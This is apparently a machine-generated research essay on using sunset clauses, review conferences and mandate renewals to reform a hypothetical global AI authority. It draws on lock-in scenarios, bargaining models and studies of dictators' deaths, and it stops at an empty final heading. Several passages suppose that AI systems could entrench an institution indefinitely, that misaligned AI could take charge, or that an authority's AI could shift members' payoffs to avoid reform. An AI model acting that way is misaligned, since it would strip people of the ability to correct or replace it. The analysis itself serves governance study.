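# Sunset clauses, review conferences and mandate renewals as scheduled chances to reform a global AI authority

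## What scheduled transition points are and why a global AI authority might need them

A scheduled transition point is a date or trigger, fixed in advance, at which the members of an institution must renew, renegotiate or review it. Treaties, trade agreements, peacekeeping missions and international organisations have all had them. Drafters usually include them for practical reasons. A government that distrusts a new body will sign more readily if it knows the terms will be reconsidered, and a legislature that is unsure about a law can commit to reviewing it later.

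Some writers on the long-term governance of artificial intelligence hope for more from these dates. They have in mind a global AI authority, a hypothetical international body with power over the development or use of advanced AI worldwide. If governments built one and it turned out badly, the usual ways bad regimes end might not work on it, and a date in its founding treaty could be one of the few remaining chances to reform it.

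### How AI could remove succession as a weak point

Entrenched regimes have often loosened their control when a ruler died. The successor lacks the dead ruler's hold over the army, the police and the party, and has to bargain for their support. For a while, people can press demands that would have been hopeless a year earlier. A limited period like this, in which normally impossible changes become possible, is called a reform window.

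Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could close this window permanently. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go.) They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They then examine what has made institutions drift or fall in the past and ask which of those causes would still operate.

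Founders who want an institution to keep to its purpose can today leave only written instructions, which convey little about how they would handle situations they didn't foresee. Nobody can now work out, for example, what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas that later technology raised. A stored AI mind could spend a long time with the founders, learning how they would apply each rule in awkward cases, and the institution could then keep it unaltered and consult it whenever something new came up. Keeping it unaltered is easy. If several copies of a file exist and the machine uses the version that most of them agree on, the chance that random damage corrupts the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. With copies spread across the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

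Rulers have always had to delegate to people who have their own wishes and who eventually grow old and hand over to others. AI staff need not have either problem, provided that somebody has worked out how to give them the intended goals. They might still drift as they learned on the job, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest precautions such as often resetting routine workers to a well-tested version and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For a big decision, the institution could load many fresh copies of the original mind, brief them differently, and have them argue it out. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to settling American constitutional disputes by calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. An institution that feared drift enough could also keep its staff away from any argument that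 tended to change their minds, though this would halt progress in philosophy.

The same staff would also rule out a coup. A coup succeeds when soldiers or security forces join it or choose not to stop it. If loyal AI systems hold those posts, plotters have nobody to win over. An uprising without such help would face overwhelming force and an opponent that could watch every citizen individually. A change of leader would also be less useful to reformers. A new leader has to bargain with his supporters because they could back someone else. If they can't, reformers have much less opportunity to win concessions.

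A global AI authority might never change leaders. Medical progress could end human ageing, and AI systems in charge would not age. MacAskill, who calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of power, imagines that Stalin in the 1950s could upload his mind, or train a close imitation of it, and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He argues that this regime could go on indefinitely without outside interference, and a worldwide authority would face none. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. If one body governed everyone, there would be no societies outside its rule to compare with.

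How much rulers' deaths have mattered is open to dispute. Caplan held that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues report an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing disappeared. The two claims may be compatible. Most dictators presumably lose office to rivals before they die of old age, so a cure for ageing would add little to the average. Mortality is a greater threat to the few regimes that have already dealt with their rivals, and an authority run by loyal AI would resemble those regimes.

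The argument is weakest on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend for them. Finnveden and colleagues call their points about storage and defence against attack solid, but are less sure about alignment. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They think that solving an easier version of the problem would be enough, because human-level AI would suffice and a dominant institution could ban competing systems, giving it time to use slow and expensive methods. If alignment failed, they expect that misaligned AI would be more likely to end up in charge than that ordinary politics would return. They argue that such stability is feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to try to achieve it.

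The outcome is usually called lock-in, meaning that nobody can still change an institution or its values, from inside or outside. Finnveden and colleagues prefer a definition based on probability, in which a feature of the future is locked in once its range of plausible outcomes has shrunk sharply. The difference matters for anything that depends on a vote because, as MacAskill points out, the people in power may be able to change course and never do it. Neither work treats all stability as bad. Finnveden and colleagues see a case for institutions that resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting. A scheduled transition point could be one of those sources.

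### What a global AI authority might look like

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill proposes an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and safeguards against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. Governments would set up such a body deliberately.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a less deliberate route. Whoever first builds AGI has to decide what it will obey, and the obvious answer is the project's own governing board. If AI progress then ran fast enough, the project might become so much more powerful than any state that its board would be a de facto world government. This is speculative, and it depends on how fast AI progress is, how long it lasts and how concentrated it is. If it happened, rules that a few governments wrote for a research consortium would become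 something like a world constitution. It would then matter a great deal whether the drafters had thought to include an end date when they set up the project.

### Four devices and what separates them

A sunset clause ends a law, treaty or body on a set date unless someone renews it. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, had a founding treaty with a fifty-year term. The treaty expired on 23 July 2002, as CVCE's *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty* records. A review conference is a scheduled meeting of a treaty's members to assess it, and the treaty continues whatever they decide. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold one every five years.

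A mandate renewal is a periodic vote that a body needs to keep its authority to act. UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force set up in Lebanon in 1978, depends on such votes. In August 2025 the Security Council extended its mandate "for a final time", until 31 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2790 (2025), Security Council Extends Mandate* (2025). An interim agreement is a first agreement that commits its members to negotiate a replacement by a set time. Governments used one in 1964 to found Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

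Four features help predict what will happen at a scheduled transition point: the outcome if no decision is made, the body that decides on renewal, the number of votes needed, and the time between transition points. These features can vary within each type, and they are better predictors than whether the transition point is called a sunset clause, a review conference or a mandate renewal.

The default outcome is what happens if the parties decide nothing. The institution either ends (a lapse default) or continues unchanged (a continuation default). Intelsat's founding agreement had the word "interim" in its title, but Article XV, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), kept it in force until its replacement took effect. Governments that failed to agree on a replacement would have stayed on the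 old terms until they did. By contrast, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, lapsed in February 2026, leaving no treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes.

Drafters can also combine the two. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a sixteen-year term that ends in July 2036. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that the parties could extend it at a first joint review in July 2026. Canada and Mexico agreed to another sixteen years but the United States declined, so the 2036 end date remains. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* reports that the agreement stays in force and that the three governments must now review it every year.

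| On the scheduled date | Lapse default | Continuation default |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree on reform | The reformed institution goes on | The reformed institution goes on |
| Members cannot agree | The institution ends | The institution goes on unchanged |
| Who can afford to wait | Members content to have no institution | Members content with the present rules |
| What a reformer can threaten | To withhold renewal | Little, short of leaving |
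| Main danger | A gap in authority | A meeting that changes nothing |

The renewing body is whoever has the power to decide on renewal. A ruler's death probably creates an opening for change in large part because the dead ruler has no say in the bargaining over the succession. When an institution reaches its renewal date, however, its officials are still in their posts. If they or their allies make up the renewing body, the date may only give them a chance to reappoint themselves.

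The effect of a voting rule depends on whether the institution lapses or continues by default. If every decision requires unanimity and the default is lapse, any one member can end the institution, or threaten to end it and demand concessions. If the default is continuation, a single member can block any change. The Lebanon vote shows how much one state can do when renewal needs its consent. The American delegate told the Council that her country would not support another extension, and China's delegate blamed the force's end on the "stubborn insistence of a permanent member".

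A long interval between scheduled dates gives incumbents time to entrench themselves. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders of a world government who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty. If the first renewal date fell late in that process, there might be nobody left who could use it. Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for the interval, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) mentions the amount of computation done as another.

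### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson made the classic case for a lapse default in a letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the use of it only while they live, so one generation cannot bind the next. He used the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables to calculate how long a law could last. By those tables, half of the people aged 21 and over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires at the end of that term.

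Jefferson also argued that a law that expires is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". He anticipated the objection that a new generation can always repeal what it dislikes. He answered that a power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way "fairly and without impediment". He thought it never could, because representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, bribery corrupts them, and various checks stand in the way of every proposal.

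Madison reversed that reasoning in his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. The obstacles that make a law hard to repeal make it just as hard to renew, so under regular expiry a deadlock would leave no law in place instead of an outdated one. He expected regular expiry to create new factions, lower property values as each deadline approached, and risk an interregnum, a period with no government. He preferred to infer consent from silence, which amounts to a continuation default. Even so, he said he would be glad to see Jefferson's principle on record as a limit on what the living impose on their successors.

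Both men's worries still apply. In late November 2026, with about a month of UNIFIL's mandate left, Naharnet's *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan for what comes next* (2026) described the kind of gap Madison feared. Both dangers would be larger with a global AI authority. A lapse could remove any limits it had been enforcing on dangerous AI, and a continuation could give a bad authority more years to entrench itself.

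### What would count as success

The question is whether a date known in advance can open a window for reform, as rulers' deaths have done. It does so only if there is a change in who holds power or in the rules. A conference that meets on time, reviews every article and adjourns without changing either does not qualify. An expiry with no replacement is harder to classify. The end of New START changed the rules, which shows that the date had force, but no better arrangement replaced the treaty.

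Intelsat meets the standard. The 1964 agreement set 1 January 1970 as the target for permanent arrangements, but these took effect only in February 1973. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent, but the permanent arrangements capped its share at 40 per cent, and the American company COMSAT lost the management of the system. Because the United States had expected to end up weaker, Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant member will sometimes honour a promise to renegotiate, but much weaker evidence that a scheduled date can sway a member that has decided to resist.

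## What bargaining theory predicts when an agreement is due to expire

A member that likes an institution as it is has little reason to bargain over it unless refusing would leave that member worse off. An expiry date can make refusing worse for that member. Simple models from economics and political science show how who gains from the expiry date depends on what each member would have left if the talks failed.

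### Why governments choose a limited term

Governments often expect a treaty to benefit them as a group without knowing how the gains will be divided. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, models this problem by treating a treaty as an experience good, something people can judge only by using it. If a permanent treaty turned out to favour the other side, the disappointed government would have to put up with it or break it. Under a limited term, the two governments can see how the treaty works and then correct the division of gains.

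Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), as summarized in a reader's 2011 notes, models two states that care about the future, dislike risk and start with the same beliefs, which they update as evidence comes in. The model assumes that a treaty covering every contingency would be impractical to write, and that negotiating, renegotiating or breaking a treaty imposes some loss on the states. The simplest version has two periods. Each state names a division of the expected gains, and talks continue only if they name the same one. They then choose among no agreement, one agreement that lasts both periods, and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between.

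The choice of a limited term depends on agreement uncertainty, which is the variance of the gains that the treaty itself might bring a state, and on noise, which is the variance in outcomes from everything else. A limited term becomes more attractive as agreement uncertainty rises, because there is more to correct, and less attractive as noise rises, because the parties learn less from experience.

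A textbook calculation, simpler than Koremenos's model, shows the size of the effect. If the agreement uncertainty U and the noise N both follow bell curves, one period of experience reduces the uncertainty by U²/(U + N). When U is 4 and N is 1, the reduction is 3.2, or four fifths of what the parties didn't know. If N rises to 12, the reduction falls to 1, or one quarter. The states should choose the limited term when the benefit of this reduction outweighs the burden of a second negotiation.

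Both quantities would probably be high for a global AI authority. Nobody can say today which countries would gain most from such a body, which favours a limited term. But AI would also be changing economies and armies for many reasons unrelated to the authority, so members might reach the first renewal date still unsure what the authority had done for them. A longer first term would give them more evidence but would also give incumbents more time to entrench themselves.

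The model gives less reason to expect reform in the long run. Renegotiation in the model adjusts for what the states have learned but leaves their relative bargaining power unchanged. In the version with an unlimited future, the states choose between a permanent agreement and one limited agreement followed by a permanent one. Once they know how the gains are distributed, they no longer need an expiry date. This explains why founders might accept one early correction, but not why they would keep an expiry date in place for a danger that appears thirty years later.

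Members can also leave because they learn that an agreement favours others. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2023) models an agreement that favours one of two parties, though neither knows at first which. Either can quit at any time, and does so once it is convinced enough that the agreement favours the other. Such agreements generally end too early or last too long. Clear precedents speed up the learning and so can shorten an agreement, while vague terms prolong it. The paper's example is the World Trade Organization, where the United States came to think that dispute rulings treated it unfairly and disabled the dispute system it had helped to create. A scheduled renegotiation might keep a disappointed member from leaving, if the others were willing to offer it more.

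Some governments want an expiry date because they expect to be stronger when it comes. A rising state that signs terms it can't easily leave gives up the chance to demand better ones later. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that such a state will often insist on a larger share now or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal or sunset clause. In the talks over the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix quotas that reflected their dominance, while African producers with fast-growing output wanted flexibility. They settled the dispute by agreeing to a limited term with a renegotiation at the end.

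### How a bad fallback strengthens whoever writes the proposal

Whether an expiring law is easier to manage than one that needs a repeal, as Thomas Jefferson thought, depends on who drafts the renewal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies votes in which one official, the agenda setter, makes a single proposal that voters can only accept or reject. The setter, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest budget that will pass. If voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a fallback level that the law has already set.

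Suppose the median voter wants a school budget of 100 and minds overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is 80, she will vote for anything up to 120. If the fallback is zero and the schools would close, she will vote for anything up to 200. For fallbacks below her ideal, the setter can get twice the ideal minus the fallback, so every unit taken off the fallback adds one to the budget. If the fallback is 100 or more, the setter can't get a budget above it. Romer and Rosenthal proved that, for a much wider range of preferences, a worse fallback never leads to a smaller budget and can lead to a larger one, as long as the setter controls the agenda.

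Oregon's school districts provided a test. The fallback budget depended on a figure from 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year, and in many districts it was zero. From 1987 to 1990 the state instead set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

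The 1978 paper also discussed sunset laws. Congress was then considering a bill that would have required federal programmes to obtain new authorisation at least every five years and to justify their budgets from zero. Going beyond their formal results, Romer and Rosenthal suggested that this could strengthen agencies whose work a majority was unwilling to lose. If the committees were too busy to draft alternatives, an agency could propose its own budget and rely on the threat of closure to get it passed. They thought a fallback budget above zero would control such agencies' budgets better.

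A global AI authority could be the extreme case, because if its closure would leave dangerous systems unregulated, members might accept almost any renewal text, including one that gave it more power. Two changes to the charter would weaken that threat. The charter could let members propose competing texts, or it could provide that a failed renewal leaves a smaller body in place, such as one with inspectors but no emergency powers. The second change would also reduce the pressure on members to agree.

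### When today's agreement becomes tomorrow's fallback

Romer and Rosenthal studied a single vote with a fallback that the setter couldn't alter. Under a continuation default, whatever members agree today becomes the fallback for their next negotiation. David Baron began the formal study of this situation in *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, which covers majority-rule legislatures. Later work on decisions that need more than one party's consent found that members consider the next round when they bargain, and often refuse changes that they would welcome in the short term.

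For example, conservatives and liberals may both want more public spending for two years during a recession. But conservatives know that liberals could later block a return to lower spending, so they resist the increase. In good times liberals resist cuts for the same reason.

Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, model this with two players and two policies, left and right. Random events shift both players' preferences in each period, and the policy changes only if both agree. A player gets θ from right and −θ from left, and votes for right only when θ exceeds a cutoff of (δ/2)(V_L − V_R). V_L and V_R are the player's expected future payoffs if the inherited policy is left or right, and δ is the weight the player puts on the future. If today's vote didn't affect the future, the cutoff would be zero and each player would vote for the policy they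 currently preferred.

The players' cutoffs reinforce each other. A player who expects disagreement defends a favourable fallback more stubbornly, which makes disagreement more likely and the fallback more valuable. In one numerical example, the players' real preferences conflict 34 per cent of the time, but they vote against each other 77 per cent of the time. Both prefer right on average, but one votes with a bias towards left because that player prefers left whenever their preferences conflict. If players are patient enough and their preferences far enough apart, they reach complete gridlock. The published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016), adds that under some conditions even players with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock.

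In this model, the distortion disappears under simple majority rule, because one median voter decides everything and has no need to protect a bargaining position. It grows as more members must consent. Making a policy easier to adopt than to reverse can also backfire. In a three-player example, left is in force 69 per cent of the time under simple majority. If a majority could still move from left to right but only a unanimous vote could move back, left's share would drop to 55 per cent if everyone voted on current preferences. But players look ahead and refuse to make a change that they may never be able to undo, so left's share rises to 99.96 per cent. A charter that made emergency powers easy to grant and hard to withdraw could therefore leave an AI authority without those powers in a real emergency.

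Dziuda and Loeper conclude that automatic sunset clauses can help, because members can respond to present conditions if every change lapses on schedule and the fallback never depends on past votes. However, if circumstances alternate between recurring states, such as boom and recession, a single fixed fallback may do worse than an inherited one, though in their example the difference is small. Members also have to agree to the sunset rule. Those whom the existing fallback favours may refuse, so members could become gridlocked over the choice of rule instead.

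Other models favour continuation. In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) model two parties that divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to their own side. They compare two default rules, one under which spending on the public good continues until both parties agree to change it and one under which it drops to zero each period. Continuation leads to more of the public good, and both parties expect to do better under it when they are patient, power changes hands often and their preferences are close. A party that will soon be out of office values a programme that its rival can't end alone. Azzimonti, Mihalache and Karpuska, in *Bargaining Over Taxes and Entitlements*, likewise find that rules requiring both sides' consent benefit society when the power to propose alternates frequently. Power would hardly change hands in a locked-in authority,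 so neither result does much to support a continuation default there.

These models differ partly in how much they assume the world changes. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) allows for both turnover in power and needs that shift over time. If all spending lapses each period, the outcome depends on who makes the proposal. That can also happen if all spending continues, or spending can get stuck at an outdated level. Combining temporary and permanent spending can avoid both problems. Suppose an efficient plan requires spending of 10, then 7, then 4. The parties can make 4 permanent and add 3 that expires after two periods and another 3 that expires after one. Each later period then begins with the right amount already in place, and no proposer can find a change that the other party would accept.

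This result strongly supports well-chosen expiry dates, but for a purpose other than reform. The dates work because the parties foresaw how their needs would change, and nobody renegotiates anything when each date arrives. If the changes are random, the result requires a rule that specifies spending for every possible state of the economy. Reformers of an AI authority would hope to correct problems that its founders did not foresee.

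### A worked example with two states

A small example shows most of these effects. States A and B belong to an AI authority that produces benefits worth 100. Under the present terms, A gets 60 and B gets 40. If the authority lapsed, A would get 30 and B would get 25.

If the agreement continues by default, A can refuse any change that leaves it with less than 60, and B has nothing to threaten it with. If the agreement lapses by default, A could lose half of what it has by refusing. Agreement would be worth 100 in total and a lapse only 55, so the two states have a surplus of 45 to divide. If they split it equally, each gets 22.5 more than it would from a lapse, which leaves A with 52.5 and B with 47.5. The expiry date has therefore shifted 7.5 from A, the favoured state, to B.

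Now suppose A pulls ahead in AI. It could manage well alone, so its payoff from a lapse rises to 55. B would face A's systems without common rules, so its payoff falls to 5. The surplus is now 40, and an equal split gives A 75 and B 25. The expiry date, which helped B before, now leaves it 15 worse off than under the present terms.

If a and b are the payoffs to A and B when the agreement lapses, an equal split gives A a total of 50 + (a − b)/2. The division depends only on a − b, so it would stay the same if a lapse became equally worse for both. B gains from the expiry date if a − b is under 20 and loses if it is over 20. An expiry date therefore helps whoever can best do without the agreement, who is often the member whose power the reformers want to limit.

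The equal split depends on neither side controlling the agenda. If one side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it keeps the whole surplus, as the agenda setter does in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

| How the members settle | A and B when lapse pays 30 and 25 | A and B when lapse pays 55 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Present terms continue | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| A makes the only offer | 75 and 25 | 95 and 5 |
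| Equal split of the surplus | 52.5 and 47.5 | 75 and 25 |
| B makes the only offer | 30 and 70 | 55 and 45 |

B gets more than its present 40 if it writes the renewal text, even after A has taken a large lead, but loses in both cases if A writes it. Control over the drafting may therefore matter as much to an authority's weaker members as the expiry date.

If A's lead is growing, B should want the expiry date to fall early, and A will try to postpone it. A state that expects to fall behind may also prefer to drop the expiry date while it still has a reasonable share to protect. In Intelsat, by contrast, the dominant member expected to weaken.

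### What expiry dates cost

The example assumes that A and B always reach a deal. Real negotiations sometimes fail even when everyone would gain from a deal, and then a useful body disappears. With the original payoffs, failure destroys 45 of the 100. Compared with continuation, a lapse default leaves B 7.5 better off if the talks succeed and 15 worse off if they fail, so B prefers it only if it thinks the chance of failure is below one third. A prefers continuation whatever the chance. Any risk of failure lowers their expected combined payoff, so the case for a lapse default has to rest on the value of a fairer or more correctable authority.

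Expiry also affects what members do in the years before the date. The economist Bård Harstad has studied this effect in climate agreements. A country that has already invested in wind power can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more at the next round. Expecting this, it invests less, which economists call a hold-up problem. In the Belfer Center's *Designing Climate Treaties*, Harstad warns that a treaty lasting only a few years can leave countries worse off than no treaty. His *Climate Contracts* (2012) finds that investment is too low both under short contracts and near the end of long ones. The best contract therefore sets tougher limits as expiry approaches, to keep countries investing.

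Harstad's remedy is to renegotiate a standing agreement instead of letting it expire. The old commitments stay in force indefinitely unless every signatory accepts new ones. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* shows that this can deliver the best possible outcome under his assumptions. But the result concerns total benefit in a model where the countries are alike. In the example with A and B, the same rule is a continuation default, so A keeps its 60. The rule may therefore be useless for taking power away from a member that has too much, even if it is very good for updating a treaty.

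Hold-up would be more severe for members of an AI authority. Suppose B closes its national AI programme and relies on the authority's systems, which reduces its payoff from a lapse from 25 to 15. At the next renewal, its share falls from 47.5 to 42.5. If B foresaw that cooperating would weaken its position in this way, it might keep the programme running in secret. Under the formula, each point that a state adds to its own lapse payoff, or takes off the other's, also raises its share of the renewed agreement by half a point. Both states would therefore have reason to build up national AI systems as the expiry date approached, even if they hoped never to use them, and many people would want an AI authority to prevent exactly this race.

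The ability to leave can also make founders less ambitious. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) finds that the best initial agreement is shallower when deeper cooperation affects the likelihood of exit.

One advantage of short terms is that they can encourage countries to join. If many countries stay out of a climate treaty, its members may prefer a short agreement, hoping that others will join later. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) shows that this can make staying out less attractive. A country that refuses to join knows that its absence will lead to a short treaty, which will reduce investment everywhere, including investment that would have benefited it. The effect requires the members to choose the length after they know who has joined. Founders of an AI authority could use it by offering a long first term only if all the leading AI powers signed.

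### How a known date helps people act together

Bargaining models usually treat each side as a single actor, but the opponents of an entrenched authority may be dozens of governments and many more citizens, none of whom wants to be the first to object. A date in the treaty could help them even if it did not change the payoffs, because they would all know when to act.

The economist Thomas Schelling called such things focal points. The American Economic Association describes an informal survey in which he asked students how they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. That answer works because each person expects others to think of it. In a passage from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) quoted in *Understanding Riots*, Schelling applies the idea to mobs, whose members have to know when to act together. A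 leader could tell them, but the authorities can identify and remove a leader, so a leaderless mob needs some other common signal. An expiry date could serve as that signal, and an authority with advanced surveillance would be very good at finding leaders but would find it harder to make people forget a date.

The political scientist John Kingdon described opportunities for reform in ordinary lawmaking as "policy windows" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). They can open without warning, such as after a disaster, but some open on schedule, when a law comes up for renewal or a budget cycle begins. Advocates who know the schedule can have a draft and a coalition ready. In Kingdon's account, they also need a problem that people recognise and a favourable political mood, neither of which the schedule provides.

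Knowing when to act may not be enough for a revolt either, because people also need to know how many others will join them. Jackson (2016) finds that a population may manage to revolt when its members know very little or a great deal about one another's wishes, but that knowing the views of just a few others can make revolt impossible. Mass protests help because turning up demands some sacrifice, which shows who is serious. By the same reasoning, meetings and preliminary votes in the year before a renewal could matter as much as the renewal date if governments had to take a public position at them.

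The authority and its allies would also know the date. They could spend years winning over wavering members, or bring the decision forward to a moment that suited them. How much a focal point helps reformers probably depends on which side gains more from time to prepare. Scattered opponents usually need that time more, since incumbents are already organised, but an authority that could monitor its opponents' preparations would lose much less by giving them notice.

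### What the models take for granted

Models that assume known payoffs leave out honest mistakes about what a lapse would bring. In the example, everyone knows that a lapse would be worth 30 to A and 25 to B. If A instead expected 60 and B expected 45, no division of 100 would satisfy both, and they would let the authority lapse, which both would regret. Countries' estimates of how they would fare with advanced AI and no common rules could easily be this wrong.

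Governments also change between signing and renewal, so founders who set a renewal date decades ahead can't know who will be bargaining when it arrives. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model talks in which one side may lose an election and its successor would negotiate from the existing agreement. The prospect of losing office can help or wreck the talks, depending on how the governments' aims differ from each other's and from the voters'.

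Most of the models also leave the institution out of the bargaining. A and B negotiate over the authority as if it were a pool of benefits. A real authority might have staff, AI systems and interests of its own, and might spend years before the expiry date changing the members' payoffs, for instance by making some of them unable to manage without it.

The models' most important assumption is that expiry is obeyed. When the term runs out, the school gets no money or the treaty stops binding, and nobody can carry on as before. The models don't address whether anyone could make a powerful AI authority stop, but B's gain in the example depends on it. Suppose that, without a renewal, the authority shuts down with probability q and otherwise continues on the present terms. If A and B bargain over average payoffs, B's gain from the expiry date falls from 7.5 to 7.5q, so even a doubtful shutdown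 would help B a little.

If an authority that outlived its mandate served A more openly, giving A 80 and B 20, B's share after bargaining would be 20 + 27.5q. B would rather keep its current 40 than bargain over a renewal unless it was more than about 73 per cent sure of a shutdown.

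## What rulers' deaths and successions show about reform

The case for scheduled dates rests on a comparison with rulers' deaths, so it helps to know how much reform those deaths have brought. Researchers can treat deaths from illness or accident as natural experiments, roughly like experiments that assign treatments at random, because their timing has little to do with politics or the economy. Comparing countries before and after every change of leader can't settle the question, because leaders often fall when a country is already in trouble. A recession, for example, might both bring down a ruler and push the country towards reform.

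### Whether it matters who rules

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) used natural and accidental deaths in office to test whether leaders affect economic growth. Of the 1,108 national leaders in their data, which covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations, since assassins may be reacting to conditions in the country. Of the remaining deaths, 57 had enough data before and after to study. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, excluding the year it occurred.

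Jones and Olken asked whether growth changed more across these deaths than it normally would. Let σ² be the normal variance of yearly growth, θ the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, and ρ the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. The change between the five-year averages before and after a death then has a variance of 2σ²/5 + 2θ²(1 − ρ). If leaders make no difference, θ is zero and only the first term remains. Jones and Olken found a variance 31 per cent larger than that term alone. With σ at 6 percentage points and no correlation between successive leaders, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, a large effect. When they ran the same test on dates five or six years before the deaths, they found nothing unusual.

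The effect came from autocracies, where θ was 2.1 points. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect, and neither did deaths of autocrats whose countries had political parties. Growth also did not consistently rise or fall after a leader died. China's growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards, but across all 57 deaths the average change was almost exactly zero.

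Later work makes the result less useful to anyone hoping to replace a particular leader. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Leaders may matter a good deal in general, but it is hard to tell which ones are good for growth.

The correlation ρ is the part of the formula most relevant to a global AI authority. If every leader were like the last, ρ would be 1, the second term would vanish, and a leader's death would change nothing, however powerful the leader had been. The same would be true of replacing a retiring AI system with an unaltered copy, and very nearly true of renewal votes that always returned the same people.

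### How often regimes survive a death

A new leader may change economic policy without changing the political system. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, concluded that most changes of leader in autocracies create opportunities for regime change, but death in office does not. They define a regime as the group in power and its rules for governing. Their summary for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012.

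| | After a death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact one year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Share of regime changes that led to democracy | 30% | 46% |

By these figures, about ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year, and about three of those gave way to democracy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the survival of most regimes to the ruler's inner circle. Its members had chosen to support him and want to keep their privileges, so they usually back a successor instead of risking a fight. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over and the political system carried on. Of the regimes that depended heavily on one person, 22 per cent collapsed when the leader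 died, compared with 6 per cent of those with a strong party or similar institution.

The table probably makes deaths look less important than they are. The other exits include coups and revolts, which tend to happen when a regime is already failing, so it isn't surprising that fewer regimes survive them. A fairer test would compare regimes whose ruler died with similar regimes whose ruler lived.

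Counting surviving regimes also misses reforms within a regime. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at post-Cold War autocrats who had ruled for at least twenty years and then left office for any reason. A year later, the same regime was in power in 45 per cent of cases, a new autocracy in 31 per cent and a democracy in 24 per cent. But repression tended to ease in the five years after the ruler left, especially if the rule had been very long and very personal. Some of this may be a return to earlier levels, because repression usually rises towards the end of such reigns, but it can still be a major change for the people living there. Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's repression while the Soviet regime survived, although Brezhnev later reversed much of this.

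Long rule seems to reduce the chance of reform when a ruler leaves. Among autocrats who left after less than twenty years, democracy followed in 48 per cent of cases, twice the share for those who served longer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think rulers who last so long have usually weakened every institution and organisation that could support a democracy. If an AI authority likewise weakened the institutions that could help change it, its second or third renewal date would offer a much smaller chance of reform than its first.

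### Which deaths lead to reform

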